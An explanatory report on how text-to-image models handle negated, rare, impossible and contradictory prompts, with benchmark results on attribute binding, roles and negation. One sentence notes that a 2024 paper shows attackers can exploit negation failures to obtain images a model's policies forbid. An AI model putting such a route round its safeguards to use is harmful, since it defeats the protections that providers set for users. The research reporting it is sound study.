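# How Image Models Depict Impossible, Negated and Contradictory Things

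## Kinds of impossible request and how image models work

A text-to-image model is a computer program that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. People make 4 billion images a week with ChatGPT and OpenAI's other products, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). Some users ask for things that are absent, improbable, physically impossible or self-contradictory, and the model often draws something more familiar instead. *Negation without Confusion* (Park, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bakery without bread, which image models often draw with bread in it. Such failures are evidence about what the model learned in training and how it uses the words of a prompt.

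The word "impossible" covers several kinds of request, and what the resulting image is evidence of depends on the kind. These kinds differ in whether a correct picture could exist and, if so, what it would show.

### Five kinds of request

A prompt for "a desk without a lamp" requests an absence. An enormous number of pictures would be correct, since any desk will do as long as no lamp stands on it. Words such as "empty", "barefoot" and "sugarless" also express absence, as Vatsa, Bharati and Singh point out in *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a survey of how image models handle negation, counting and spatial relations. They suggest that a negated prompt plausibly admits more scenes than its affirmative counterpart, and they express this as higher Shannon entropy, a measure of how widely probability spreads over the alternatives. A faithful model should show this wider spread, but a model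 that ignored the word "without" would not. Absence is also hard to check, because a lamp could be hidden behind the monitor. Vatsa and colleagues list hidden objects among the things that mislead automated scoring.

A horse riding an astronaut is rare but possible, since an astronaut on hands and knees could carry a foal. Image models have difficulty with it because their training pictures contain many people on horses and hardly any horses on people. Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues (2025) study such requests in *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts*, including a butterfly in a bee's hive, which often comes out as a butterfly on a flower. They call the clash a contextual contradiction, meaning that an artist could draw the two parts of the prompt together but the model has learned not to combine them.

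A counterfactual prompt asks for a scene contrary to real-world facts or laws, such as water frozen at room temperature, which is contrary to natural law, at least at ordinary pressure. Nobody could photograph this scene, but it is easy to describe what a picture of it should contain, for example a block of ice with sharp edges and no puddle, beside a thermometer that reads 20 °C. The thermometer matters because a picture can only show signs of temperature, and an ice cube on a kitchen table is an ordinary sight for the few minutes before it melts.

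The Penrose triangle is an impossible figure. It shows three straight beams of square cross-section forming a closed triangle, with each beam appearing to meet the next at a right angle. Each corner could be built on its own, but no solid object has straight beams and all three corners. A correct picture of the figure exists, and many books print it, but the object it seems to show is impossible. Sculptors have built objects that look like a Penrose triangle from one viewpoint, using a gap or a bend that the viewer cannot see from there.

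The last kind is the strict contradiction, and the stock example is a round square. In ordinary geometry no shape is both round and square, so no picture satisfies the words literally. Huberman and colleagues use the label "direct contradiction" and illustrate it with a girl who smiles and frowns at the same time. Their example is less strict, because an illustrator could draw a smiling mouth under a knitted brow. Whether that counts depends on how literally one reads "smile" and "frown".

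Vatsa and colleagues treat an image model as a function that assigns to each prompt a probability distribution over all possible images, p(image | prompt). Call the set of images that satisfy a prompt its correct set. The model's chance of success is the total probability it assigns to that set. For the round square, the correct set is empty, so every model has no chance of success. For the other four kinds of request, the set has members, and a failure means that the model assigns them too little probability.

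The reasons for that shortfall differ between kinds of request, so researchers will learn little from pooling them into one "impossible prompts" score. If a model puts a lamp on a desk that should have none, the fault must lie in how it gets from the word "without" to the picture, because a model that can draw desks can draw them without lamps. If it puts the astronaut on the horse instead of the reverse, it may have mixed up the roles, or it may have assigned them correctly and drawn the more common scene anyway. Distinguishing these two explanations takes an experiment. Successful images can also mislead. A model may draw a block of ice in a warm-looking room without using any knowledge of freezing points, and a flawless Penrose triangle may be a copy of a famous drawing.

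Experimenters who ask a model for a round square must first decide what counts as correct. They could accept a square with rounded corners, or a cylinder as tall as it is wide, which looks round from above and square from the side. Or they could give credit only to a system that declines to draw and points out the contradiction. The choice determines what the test measures, because a model could be good at inventing compromise shapes but poor at recognising that the request has no literal answer, or the reverse.

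Some prompts belong to more than one kind. "A bakery without bread" combines an absence with a rarity, because bakeries nearly always contain bread. Park and colleagues report that models reliably leave bread out of a picture of a room, which is only weakly associated with bread, but often fail to leave it out of a picture of a bakery. Both prompts use the word "without", so negation alone cannot fully explain the failures.

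### From prompt to picture

Most experiments on these failures concern diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps, guided by the prompt. One of Huberman and colleagues' prompts, "a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday", describes a rare but possible scene and is a useful example to follow through this process.

A text encoder first converts the prompt into a form the image generator can use. It splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. Park and colleagues note that recent models often use two encoders together. CLIP, which learned by matching pictures with their captions, supplies the overall gist, and T5, a language model, supplies finer detail. Words that often occur together influence each other's embeddings. According to Park and colleagues, the embeddings for "a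 bakery with no bread" still contain a good deal of information about bread, so part of the problem arises before the generator starts.

The generator learns to remove noise from a huge number of captioned images. In the classic version, the training program mixes an image x₀ with random noise ε in a known proportion to get xₜ = aₜx₀ + bₜε, then gives the network xₜ, the noise level t and the embeddings of the caption. The network estimates the noise, and the program adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between the estimate and the real ε. To generate a new picture, the system starts with pure noise, subtracts part of the estimated noise, and repeats. Huberman and colleagues used 50 such steps. Most systems work on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder expands into pixels at the end. Most also use guidance, which strengthens the prompt's effect by exaggerating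 the difference between two predictions, usually one made with the prompt and one without it.

Words influence the picture through attention. At each step, the model computes a weight for every token of the prompt at each patch of the unfinished image, then mixes the tokens' information into the patch in proportion to those weights. Patches also receive information from one another in this way, which helps the two halves of a wolf match. Researchers can plot the weights for a single word across the image. When Huberman and colleagues did this for "a howling wolf", they found that "howling" was strongly linked to the wolf's mouth and also to a moon. In another picture, "dragon" was linked to flames. Neither prompt mentioned the moon or fire. These maps show where information flows, which suggests but does not prove that the word "howling" caused the moon to appear.

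An experiment that changed the prompt during generation comes closer to identifying a cause. In diffusion, early steps settle the layout and the broad areas of light and dark, and later steps fill in texture and detail. With the wolf-and-bat prompt, the model's early estimates of the final image already contained a night sky and a moon, despite the word "midday", and the later steps did not remove them. Huberman and colleagues then started with "dog" and "bird" in place of "wolf" and "bat", and switched to the real prompt partway through. The scene stayed in daylight, and the animals became a wolf and a bat. Using "rat" as the stand-in for "bat" worked poorly. Rats do not fly, so the early steps produced no flying shape that could become a bat, and the final picture showed a sitting wolf with bat wings. This is a single prompt chosen as an illustration, but it fits well with the general account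 that once the early steps have settled on the usual scene, the later steps can do little to add the unusual part of the request.

### How a model acquires priors

The moon is an example of a prior, something a model tends to draw because it was common in the training data. Priors come from training; nobody programs them in. When noise has almost wiped out an image, many originals would fit what remains, and the estimate with the lowest squared error is an average of the likely ones, weighted by how often they occur with that caption. If most pictures captioned "a duck" include water, a network that fills in water will make smaller errors than one that does not. Huberman and colleagues observe that "a duck" almost always comes with water, and "a polar bear" with snow.

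Captions strengthen the effect by leaving things out. A person who labels a photograph of a duck on a pond may well write only "a duck", and then nothing in the data separates what makes the animal a duck from what tends to surround it. Captions mention absent things even less often. Hardly anyone captions a photograph of a desk by saying that it has no lamp, and Vatsa and colleagues count the rarity of negation in web captions among the main causes of failure. Even a caption with a "no" in it can mislead a model, since a photograph labelled "no dogs allowed" probably shows a sign with a dog on it.

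Priors are useful most of the time. Someone who types only "a polar bear" will probably be happy with snow. Adding snow is an error only when the user wants the bear somewhere else, and training has no separate signal for those cases.

Outsiders cannot easily check how far this applies to the newest commercial systems. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, lists public internet material and material from partner companies, users, trainers and researchers as sources of training data, but it does not describe the captions. Work on mechanisms therefore relies on models whose weights anyone can download, which tend to be older. In a paper published in October 2026, Park and colleagues tested FLUX.1 and versions of Stable Diffusion.

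### Current systems and the text that comes before the drawing

At the end of 2026, OpenAI's current image model is GPT-Image-2.6, which comes in versions named Flare and Sunburst. Google's *Nano Banana image generation* lists Nano Banana 2.1 as its main high-efficiency model. The German company Black Forest Labs released its latest model on December 3, according to its *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026). The company also offers a smaller related model with 5.6 billion parameters and downloadable weights, described in its *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026).

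Some of these products use a unified multimodal model, a single model that interprets and generates both text and images, instead of an encoder followed by a generator. Google describes Nano Banana this way, as the "native" image generation of Gemini, its general-purpose model, which can take in and produce text and pictures within one conversation. In the older design, the generator receives a fixed set of vectors from an encoder that cannot answer questions or reason. In a unified model, the knowledge that lets the system explain in words why a round square cannot exist is, at least in principle, in the same network that makes the picture. Experiments are needed to determine whether the model uses that knowledge when it draws.

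"Unified" can also refer to training on several media together. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3* (2026) describes one architecture that learns jointly from images, video and audio, on the theory that video adds motion and physical dynamics that still pictures lack. FLUX 3 is a flow model, a close relative of the diffusion model that also turns noise into an image in steps. The company wants pictures that feel grounded in the real world. This could help or hurt when a request breaks the laws of nature, since a model that better captures how water behaves may also tend more strongly to draw it that way.

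In commercial products, a language model often rewrites the prompt before the image model receives it, which affects nearly every test of these products. In an example from OpenAI's documentation, a user asks for a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf", which leaves open which animal has the scarf. The rewritten prompt puts the scarf on the otter and adds that both animals are "cute and friendly" and that the style is heartwarming. The language model could also turn "a desk without a lamp" into a description of a desk with a laptop and a notebook that doesn't mention a lamp, or quietly replace a round square with a square that has rounded corners. A good picture would then be a success for the whole system, but it wouldn't show whether the image model can handle "without".

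Some systems go further and reason before drawing. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode that adds reasoning and web search to image generation, and Google says its Nano Banana Pro uses "Thinking" to follow complex instructions. In OpenAI's safety tests, which used prompts written to provoke forbidden images, 22.0% of the pictures made without thinking broke the company's rules (685 of 3,112), compared with 6.7% of those made with it (464 of 6,944), before any filtering. OpenAI attributes the difference to training that leads the thinking model to transform a harmful request into a safe one. These tests were not about impossible objects, but they show that a reasoning stage can replace the user's request. That helps when the user wants a sensible picture, but it gets in the way if they really want the strange one.

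Researchers can partly control for this. OpenAI's *Image generation* describes two routes, one that calls the image model directly and one that goes through a language model. The second route returns the rewritten prompt with the picture, so an experimenter can read it. The direct route avoids the documented rewriting, though perhaps not every text stage inside the product. Earlier systems gave researchers less control. Microsoft warned customers using DALL-E 3, an older OpenAI model, on its Azure cloud service that they could not switch the rewriting off and that the same prompt might be rewritten in different ways. Repeating older experiments is harder still, because companies withdraw their models. OpenAI shut down gpt-image-1 on October 23, 2026, so nobody outside the company can now rerun a test on it.

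## Why attributes and roles attach to the wrong objects

"A red cube and a blue sphere" describes nothing rare or impossible, and neither colour usually goes with either shape, so if a model draws a blue cube and a red sphere, its priors do not explain the swap. Researchers call this a binding failure. Binding means attaching each attribute or role in the prompt to the right object. *CCG Diffusion* (2026), which uses grammar to steer an image model, links two patterns to binding failure: attribute leakage, where a colour or texture spreads to a neighbouring object, and object fusion, where two objects merge into one. Sometimes one of the objects does not appear at all.

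### How a colour reaches the wrong object

"A red cube and a blue sphere" and "a blue cube and a red sphere" contain the same words in a different order. The text encoder records order by adding to each token a vector for its position. Conwell and Ullman (2022), in *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, suggest that later processing in CLIP could easily drown out this signal. CLIP's training also did little to preserve it. The model learned to pick out a picture's caption from a large batch, and the nouns were usually enough because few batches contained two captions that differed only in which object was red.

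The generator has to work with whatever the encoder kept. For each patch i of the unfinished image, the model computes a vector qᵢ, called the query. For each token j of the prompt it computes two more, a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ. The attention weight of token j at patch i is

wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

where d is the length of the query and key vectors and the sum runs over all the tokens. The patch then receives Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ, a blend of the tokens' values.

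This formula does not represent grammar, and shuffling the tokens would not change the result. The fact that "red" belongs to "cube" can affect the picture only if the encoder has already built it into the keys and values, for instance by giving the two words similar keys.

The numbers below are invented. They describe one patch in the middle of the emerging sphere and exclude the words "a" and "and". The score is qᵢ·kⱼ/√d.

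| Token | Score, good binding | Weight | Score, leakage | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0 | 3% | 2 | 21% |
| cube | 0 | 3% | 0 | 3% |
| blue | 2 | 25% | 2 | 21% |
| sphere | 3 | 68% | 3 | 56% |

In the leakage case, the key for "red" matches any patch that needs a colour, whichever object the patch belongs to. Red and blue then reach the sphere in equal amounts, which may come out purple, patchy or plain red, depending on the noise. A real model repeats the calculation in many layers at every denoising step, so later rounds can correct an early error or make it worse.

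*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) used diffusion models to classify existing pictures and mapped the attention for the word "carrot" in scenes that also contained an eggplant. The attention fell on the carrot when the prompt was "an orange carrot", but the colour word redirected it to the eggplant when the prompt was "a purple carrot". Shape also transferred to the wrong object. When the model reconstructed a scene with a table and a round clock from a prompt about a square table, square forms appeared on the clock.

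*DifFRACT* (2026) intervened in the model as well as mapping its attention. For "a red apple and a blue cup", the method traced which internal features contributed to the blue of the cup. These included a few "red" features from the text, ten to a hundred times weaker than the main ones. The researchers then amplified such features in 80 images, generated from 16 prompts that each named a red and a blue object. The blue object turned red in 25% of the images, and the surroundings turned red instead in 62.5%. So "red" can reach the wrong object, but this path is normally weak, and the experiment doesn't show how often it causes errors without amplification.

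The formula may also explain how an object can vanish. At each patch the weights add up to 1 across the tokens, but nothing guarantees that every token gets a high weight somewhere. Every patch may give most of its weight to "cube", in which case no sphere appears. If "cube" and "sphere" both get their highest weights in the same region, their values mix there and the objects may fuse.

Attend-and-Excite tries to prevent this by adjusting the unfinished image until each named object has at least one patch that attends to it strongly. *The Attention Triangle in Audio-Video Models* (2026) observes that such methods treat leakage as a fault in how attention is routed. The gains can be very small on hard prompts. When Zhang and Wan (2025) applied Attend-and-Excite to Stable Diffusion 1.5 in *M3T2IBench*, the model's score for matching prompts that describe several coloured objects went from 26.7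 to 26.8 out of 100. Either the method routes attention poorly on such prompts, or routing is only part of the problem.

### Who rides whom

Roles are harder to bind than colours. A colour describes one object, but "riding" relates a rider to a mount, and "a horse riding an astronaut" differs from the familiar "an astronaut riding a horse" only in which is which. High attention to "riding" around both figures would not determine which one sits on top. The embeddings have to preserve that information, which then has to shape the layout during the early denoising steps.

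Conwell and Ullman ran the first large test of roles and relations, on OpenAI's DALL-E 2. They chose 15 relations, eight physical (such as "in", "on" and "under") and seven between agents (such as "pushing" and "helping"). For each relation they drew five pairs at random from a list of 12 objects and characters, which gave prompts like "a box on a knife". DALL-E 2 made 18 images for each of the 75 prompts, and 169 participants marked the images that matched the prompt.

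On average, participants accepted 22.2% of the images. They accepted 28.4% for agent relations and 16.9% for physical ones, though Conwell and Ullman suspect that viewers were generous with vague agent relations, since a picture of one robot touching another could pass for "helping". No relation scored significantly above 50%. "Touching" had the highest average, at 42%, but participants accepted 87% of the images for "a child touching a bowl" and only 11% for "a monkey touching an iguana". If the model had a general grasp of touching, the gap should have been much smaller. Conwell and Ullman also point out that DALL-E 2 easily drew a spoon in a cup but not a cup on a spoon, and conclude that even its successes probably came from familiar pictures. The spoon and cup comparison changes the preposition as well as the order, so it isn't a clean test of roles.

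Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*, repeated the experiment with DALL-E 3, rewording 25 prompts to satisfy OpenAI's content rules. DALL-E 3 rewrites prompts automatically, so they compared the prompt it had used with the original and tried again until the two were identical. Agreement improved for every relation they compared, and for "in", "on" and "near" it rose from below 40% to above 80%.

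They then swapped the two objects in 30 prompts, so that "a tiger chasing a rabbit" became "a rabbit chasing a tiger". Agreement dropped significantly, most for "chasing", "on" and "in". It barely changed for "near" and "touching", where the swap leaves the scene the same. The cause could be mixed-up roles or a bias towards the more common scene. To test for that bias, Fu and colleagues used a language model to estimate the probability of each prompt as a sentence. More probable prompts produced better pictures, but the correlation was only 0.09. Rarity measured this way explains very little, so a real weakness in binding could still be part of the cause. However, the probability of a sentence is only a rough measure of how often a scene appears in training pictures.

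The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the horse and the astronaut the best-known case by using them in 2022 to dispute Google's claim that its Imagen model had a deep understanding of language. In *Image generation: Still crazy after all these years*, Marcus (2025) retried the prompt on Imagen 4 and got no correct picture in four attempts. He also retried an old prompt for a red cone on a grey cube on a blue cylinder, with a green cube nearby. Imagen 4 came close but still attached some features to the wrong blocks. OpenAI's o3 did better on some of his older examples.

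Four attempts are too few to estimate reliably how often a model fails. Google's current image models also belong to its Nano Banana series. The horse and astronaut test is less reliable now that it is famous, because a company could train a model on it specifically. Marcus therefore asked ChatGPT for a tree on top of a monkey. It drew a tree growing out of the monkey and acknowledged the error in words, but could not correct the picture.

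### Retests with unusual bodies and machines

Marcus also tested prompts for objects with unusual parts, such as a rabbit with four ears, with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. In November 2024 they gave 17 prompts to ChatGPT, which used DALL-E 3 for pictures at the time. They explained the mistake after each wrong picture, allowing up to three attempts per prompt. Thirteen of the prompts failed all three times (Marcus and Davis, 2024).

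Davis (2025), in *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*, repeated the 17 prompts in July 2025 and added one. By then ChatGPT used GPT-4o's own image generation. Davis now counted 11 failures in 2024, probably because he marked borderline pictures more leniently. For example, he calls the 2024 picture of a gold aeroplane with purple wings "arguably correct". In 2025, ChatGPT failed on four of those 11 prompts and on the new one, for a total of five failures in 18.

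In one of the five failures, GPT-4o gave an aeroplane eagle's wings but kept its ordinary wings too. In the others, it drew a full coffee cup with open holes in its sides, a wheelless bicycle with a broken chain, and two bicycles whose pedals were hidden or misaligned. None of the five simply put a colour on the wrong part. GPT-4o drew a white bicycle with green wheels correctly at the first attempt, though the same prompt had failed three times in 2024. Davis had picked the prompts by hand and was the only judge, but the results suggest that by mid-2025 the model handled colours better than how the parts of a machine fit together.

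### Several requirements at once

A model that can bind one colour or place one object may still fail when a prompt asks for both. The central claim of the survey by Vatsa and colleagues is that models that handle negation, counting or spatial relations one at a time fail badly when a prompt combines them. They define a ratio ρ, the actual success rate on combined prompts divided by the product of the separate success rates. If the three skills fail independently, ρ equals 1. A value below 1 means that they interfere, for example because enforcing the layout spoils the count. In the survey's hypothetical example, a model has a 70% success rate on each skill. Independence would give 0.7³, or 34%, on combined prompts, and a ρ of 0.58 would reduce this to about 20%.

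*GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) provides data that can test part of the claim. The original GenEval, from 2023, has 553 simple prompts about one or two kinds of object, with colours, positions and counts up to four. GenEval 2 has 800 longer prompts, each with three to ten "atoms" (objects, attributes, relations and counts). For example, "three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five. Human annotators checked the images atom by atom, and a prompt counted as correct only if every atom was right.

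The table gives the human scores in percent, with rewritten prompts for every model except Stable Diffusion 2.1. The last column gives the calculated share of whole prompts a model would get right if all atoms were equally hard and failed independently.

| Model | GenEval | GenEval 2, atoms | GenEval 2, whole prompts | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 42.5 | 33.7 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
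| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 92.8 | 69.7 | 19.0 | 13.2 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 95.3 | 80.4 | 29.5 | 27.4 |
| Qwen-Image | 94.8 | 85.3 | 35.8 | 38.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 96.7 | 84.4 | 32.3 | 35.8 |

Success collapses on long prompts mostly because the chances of meeting each requirement multiply. Three of the five models did better than they would if the requirements were independent, and the other two did only slightly worse. This calculation is rough because some requirements are harder than others. Qwen-Image drew the right objects 99% of the time but put them in the right relative positions only 60% of the time. GenEval 2 also leaves out negation, so "no" could still interfere heavily with the other requirements. Kamath and colleagues report that success on the longest prompts was close to zero, below the roughly 10% that independence would give, so requirements may interfere with each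 other once there are enough of them.

M3T2IBench tests models on 10,000 prompts that describe up to five objects, often several of one type, such as three mobile phones in yellow, black and red. Zhang and Wan used detection software to find the objects and their colours, then matched them to the prompt in the way most favourable to the model. Stable Diffusion 3 got 66.9% of colours and relations right and FLUX.1-dev 65.7%. DALL-E 3, which they tested on only 100 prompts, got 60.5%. Among prompts with four objects, accuracy usually fell as more of the objects belonged to the same type. A plausible reason is that "phone" has nearly the same key in the attention formula each time it occurs, so the model has little basis for matching a patch to a particular phone.

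Accuracy also fell almost linearly as prompts stated more spatial relations. The added relations may interfere with the rest of the prompt, but the decline could also occur without interference, because the score pools colours with relations. Relations are harder, so each one added lowers the average even if the model handles everything else just as well.

### Whether attention is the obstacle

Vatsa and colleagues trace the collapse partly to training data. They report that scenes with more than five objects to count make up under 2% of samples, and arrangements with several relations under 5%. They also make the stronger claim that continuous attention is fundamentally unsuited to discrete logic. An instruction such as "exactly three" is either satisfied or not, but attention blends information in varying proportions and has no step that counts. They add that satisfying many spatial constraints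 at once is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently.

The mathematics doesn't support a conclusion that strong. Attention weights come from exponentials, so they diverge quickly as the gap between scores grows. If "blue" scores 10 points above "red" at some patch, it gets about 22,000 times the weight, which is effectively a discrete choice. Training may fail to produce such gaps, but the formula allows them. NP-hardness concerns the worst cases as problems grow, and arranging three apples beside a vase isn't a hard case for any method.

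Results since 2022 support the same conclusion. The models in the table above all use attention, and scores on GenEval rose from 42.5% to 96.7%. The survey's evidence that larger models do not help comes from the 2023 and 2024 papers on DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 3. If atoms fail more or less independently, ordinary improvement can help a lot, since a model with 99% accuracy per atom would get about 94% of GenEval 2's prompts completely right.

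A weaker version of the claim still holds, which is that a single pass through an image model is an unreliable way to meet many exact requirements. *EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) adds a checking program to FLUX.2-Klein-9B, a small open model. The program turns the prompt into a fixed list of requirements, checks the image against each one using detectors and other tools, and then edits the image or generates a new one. This raised the automatic score for whole prompts on GenEval 2 from 34.2% to 71.5%, with about 14 image generations or edits per prompt. Generating 32 images and keeping the one that a judge model rated highest reached only 41.6%. The generator was unchanged, so it and its editing mode could already produce most of the required pictures when given specific feedback. The checker uses a vision-language model from the family that normally scores GenEval 2, so the two may make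 the same mistakes and the true gain may be somewhat smaller.

### What 2026 models get right

Image models have largely solved the problem of giving two objects their own colours, but older automatic scores understate this. *Mage-Flow* (2026) reports recent models still clustered below 0.9 on GenEval, with FLUX.2-dev and Qwen-Image at 0.87 and Nano Banana Pro at 0.83. But Kamath and colleagues found that GenEval's software marks good pictures as wrong, which lowered the score of the newest model they tested by up to 17.7 percentage points. Prompt rewriting explains part of the improvement. It raised FLUX.1-dev from 73.1% to 95.3% in human judgments, though Qwen-Image and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image passed 92% without it.

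Image models also handle longer lists of attributes well. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) reports that, on the T2I-CoReBench benchmark, Qwen-Image scored 91.0 out of 100 for prompts with many attributes and 80.0 for prompts with many relations. Improving the text side of the system raised these scores to 95.5 and 87.7, while a comparison model conditioned on ordinary language reached 93.0 and 82.5. The relation scores rose more than the attribute scores, as one would expect if the embeddings had been losing information about who does what to whom.

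Counting and geometry now cause more trouble than colour. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad, 2026) tested four commercial systems on the 48 most complex descriptions from a collection of about 7,000 photographs. Nano Banana Pro scored 84.8 out of 100 and FLUX.2 scored 82.3, ahead of Ideogram 3.0 at 65.7 and Hunyuan 3.0 at 63.3. The scoring had a separate category for attributes on the wrong object, but the two leaders lost points mainly through wrong counts and malformed shapes. Each system made only one image per prompt, so the small gap between the leaders is weak evidence that one is better than the other.

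Image models still fail most prompts that are much harder. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) contains 801 of these, including one for 23 dice that add up to 131. Nano Banana Pro met all the requirements for 23.9% of the prompts, GPT-Image-2.5 for 14.9% and the open model FLUX.2-dev for 3.5%. Few of the prompts test colour binding, so the low scores do not contradict the good results on simpler prompts.

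Hu and colleagues also had the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the prompts for GPT-Image-2.5, which raised the image model's overall score to 33.0%. Its score on tasks that need a hidden calculation, like the dice, rose from 6.5% to 55.8% because the language model could do the calculation in advance. Its score on spatial and three-dimensional tasks fell from 18.4% to 12.5%. GPT-6 Astra, which drew by writing the code for a web page, had the best overall score, 40.5%, but its pictures were less attractive and it completed only 26.7% of the spatial tasks.

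## How well image models obey "no", "not" and "without"

GenEval and GenEval 2 don't test negation, and testing it takes more than adding a few prompts. A picture passes an ordinary test if it contains what the prompt requests, but it passes a negation test if something is missing, which can happen for reasons unrelated to the word "not".

### Why negation is hard to score

*NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) describes four difficulties in testing whether image models handle negation. Cups rarely fly, so a model that ignores "not" will still draw a correct picture of "a cup that is not flying". A model can also satisfy "a non-wooden bench" by leaving out the bench. Negation often makes a prompt longer, so a model has more to get wrong in "a red cup with no spoon" than in "a red cup", whether or not it can handle "no". Finally, the software that checks the picture may misread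 negation.

Elfatairy and colleagues measured this last problem by recruiting 36 people to check 600 generated images. Three people checked each image, answering a yes-or-no question about every object and statement in the prompt. Eight judge models, vision-language models that assess whether an image matches its prompt, answered the same questions. For "a non-wooden bench", the question was whether the bench was wooden, and the right answer was no. The researchers then asked the judge models whether the bench was non-wooden.

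All eight judges agreed less with the humans when the question was negative. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, fell from 0.74 to 0.67 for the best judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, and from 0.69 to 0.50 for InternVL3.5-8B. Reversing a question should always reverse the answer, but Qwen3-VL-32B changed its answer for only 77.5% of the negated statements, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B for 40.7%. CLIPScore, an older measure that compares the embeddings of the image and the prompt, ranked images with a correlation of 0.39 to the human ranking for prompts with one positive statement, but −0.01 for prompts with one negated statement.

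The human annotators also disagreed more about negated statements. All three gave the same answer for 88.3% of the positive statements but only 70.2% of the negated ones. Elfatairy and colleagues conclude that negation is harder for people too. However, the annotators answered only the positive version of each question, so borderline pictures, such as a bench with wooden slats on a metal frame, may explain the disagreement better.

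### DALL-E 3 and the room without an elephant

Conwell, Tawiah-Quashie and Ullman (2024), in *Relations, Negations, and Numbers*, tested DALL-E 3 on a very easy form of negation. They asked for "something that is not a" knife, potato, spoon, frog, sheep or snail, so a system that ignored the prompt and drew a random object would nearly always pass. For each object, they collected 18 images with the prompt unchanged and 18 after ChatGPT had rewritten it, making 216 in all. Then 29 participants marked the images that matched the original request.

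On average, participants accepted 12.3% of the images from unchanged prompts, far worse than drawing at random, so including the word "snail" must have made snails more likely to appear. Rewriting the prompts raised the figure to 40.7%. About 13% of the rewrites replaced the unwanted object with another, such as an apple for a potato, and Conwell and colleagues expected these to work almost every time. Another 71% kept the unwanted word and added suggestions, which often produced pictures of both the potato and the suggested alternatives. The other 16% left the request largely unchanged.

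A room without an elephant became the popular version of this test. Rooms rarely contain elephants, so the model's prior favours the correct picture, whereas for a bakery without bread it favours the wrong one. If an elephant appears, it is almost certainly because the prompt mentioned it. *No elephants*, a March 2025 post on One Useful Thing, attributed the error to the separate image generators that chatbots had used until then, which added elephants because the prompt mentioned them. According to the post, GPT-4o's new built-in image generation guaranteed a room with no elephants.

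In *Why Can't ChatGPT*, an undated thread on OpenAI's forum, one user says that the elephant prompt works only sometimes. Another asked for a room without a bear rug and got a bear and a rug. *Do not think about pink elephant!* (2024) compares the problem to the "white bear" effect, in which people who are told not to think of a white bear find it hard not to. The paper also shows that attackers can use the problem to produce pictures that a model's policies forbid. The comparison is limited, since someone who cannot stop thinking about a bear can still draw a room without one.

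### A red cup and a non-red cup

Elfatairy and colleagues built NegT2IBench, a benchmark of 4,800 prompts about 79 kinds of everyday object. The prompts negate colours, materials and four types of relation (direction, distance, relative size and depth), but never the objects themselves. A picture passes only if every named object appears, so a model cannot succeed by leaving one out. A language model chose the combinations, keeping those in which the forbidden property could reasonably appear. Each prompt has up to two positive and two negated statements. Within each category, prompts with the same number of statements also name the same number of objects, which separates the effect of "not" from the effect of length.

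The researchers scored the images with object detectors and measuring software instead of a judge model. Agreement with the human majority was 0.72 for whole images, close to the best judge model's, and 0.56 for individual negated statements. They had set some of the software's thresholds using 140 of the same 600 images, so agreement on new images may be slightly lower.

They tested eleven models with downloadable weights, counting two versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, and generated four images per prompt, 211,200 in total. The table gives the percentage of fully correct images for six of the models.

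| Model | One positive | One negated | Two positive | One of each | Two negated | Two of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 76.3 | 42.6 | 50.1 | 22.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| FLUX.2-klein-9B | 72.8 | 29.0 | 49.0 | 20.0 | 14.6 | 4.8 |
| Qwen-Image | 67.5 | 35.2 | 38.3 | 21.0 | 19.1 | 5.2 |
| BLIP3-o NEXT | 67.2 | 48.7 | 41.7 | 27.8 | 28.1 | 6.2 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 55.2 | 54.8 | 31.0 | 21.8 | 25.8 | 4.7 |
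| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 36.1 | 44.1 | 7.3 | 9.7 | 14.0 | 0.5 |

Nine of the eleven models did worse with one negated statement than with one positive statement. The exceptions were the two versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which probably got some negated statements right by accident. A model that often fails to make a cup red when asked will also often fail to make it red when told not to, which counts as a success. Janus-Pro-7B may also have benefited from this, since it has the best score for one negated statement but a fairly low score for one positive statement. A small drop therefore doesn't show that a model handles negation well.

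Accuracy fell most for colour, from an average of 85.0% across the models for prompts like "a red cup" to 31.3% for prompts like "a non-red cup". The second request should be easier, since a cup of any other colour will do. The software gives the cup a score for each colour, then counts it as red if the score for red is within 0.5 points of the highest, and as non-red otherwise.

Under these rules, a model that drew the same picture for "non-red" as for "red" would score at most about 15%, because about 85% of its cups would be red. A model that ignored "non-red" altogether and chose evenly among the benchmark's ten colours would draw a cup of an acceptable colour nine times out of ten, and would score at least 76% even after allowing for missing or extra cups. The second figure is rough, because objects do not come in ten equally common colours, but the observed 31.3% is much closer to the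 first. The models therefore seem to respond strongly to "red" and only weakly to "non-".

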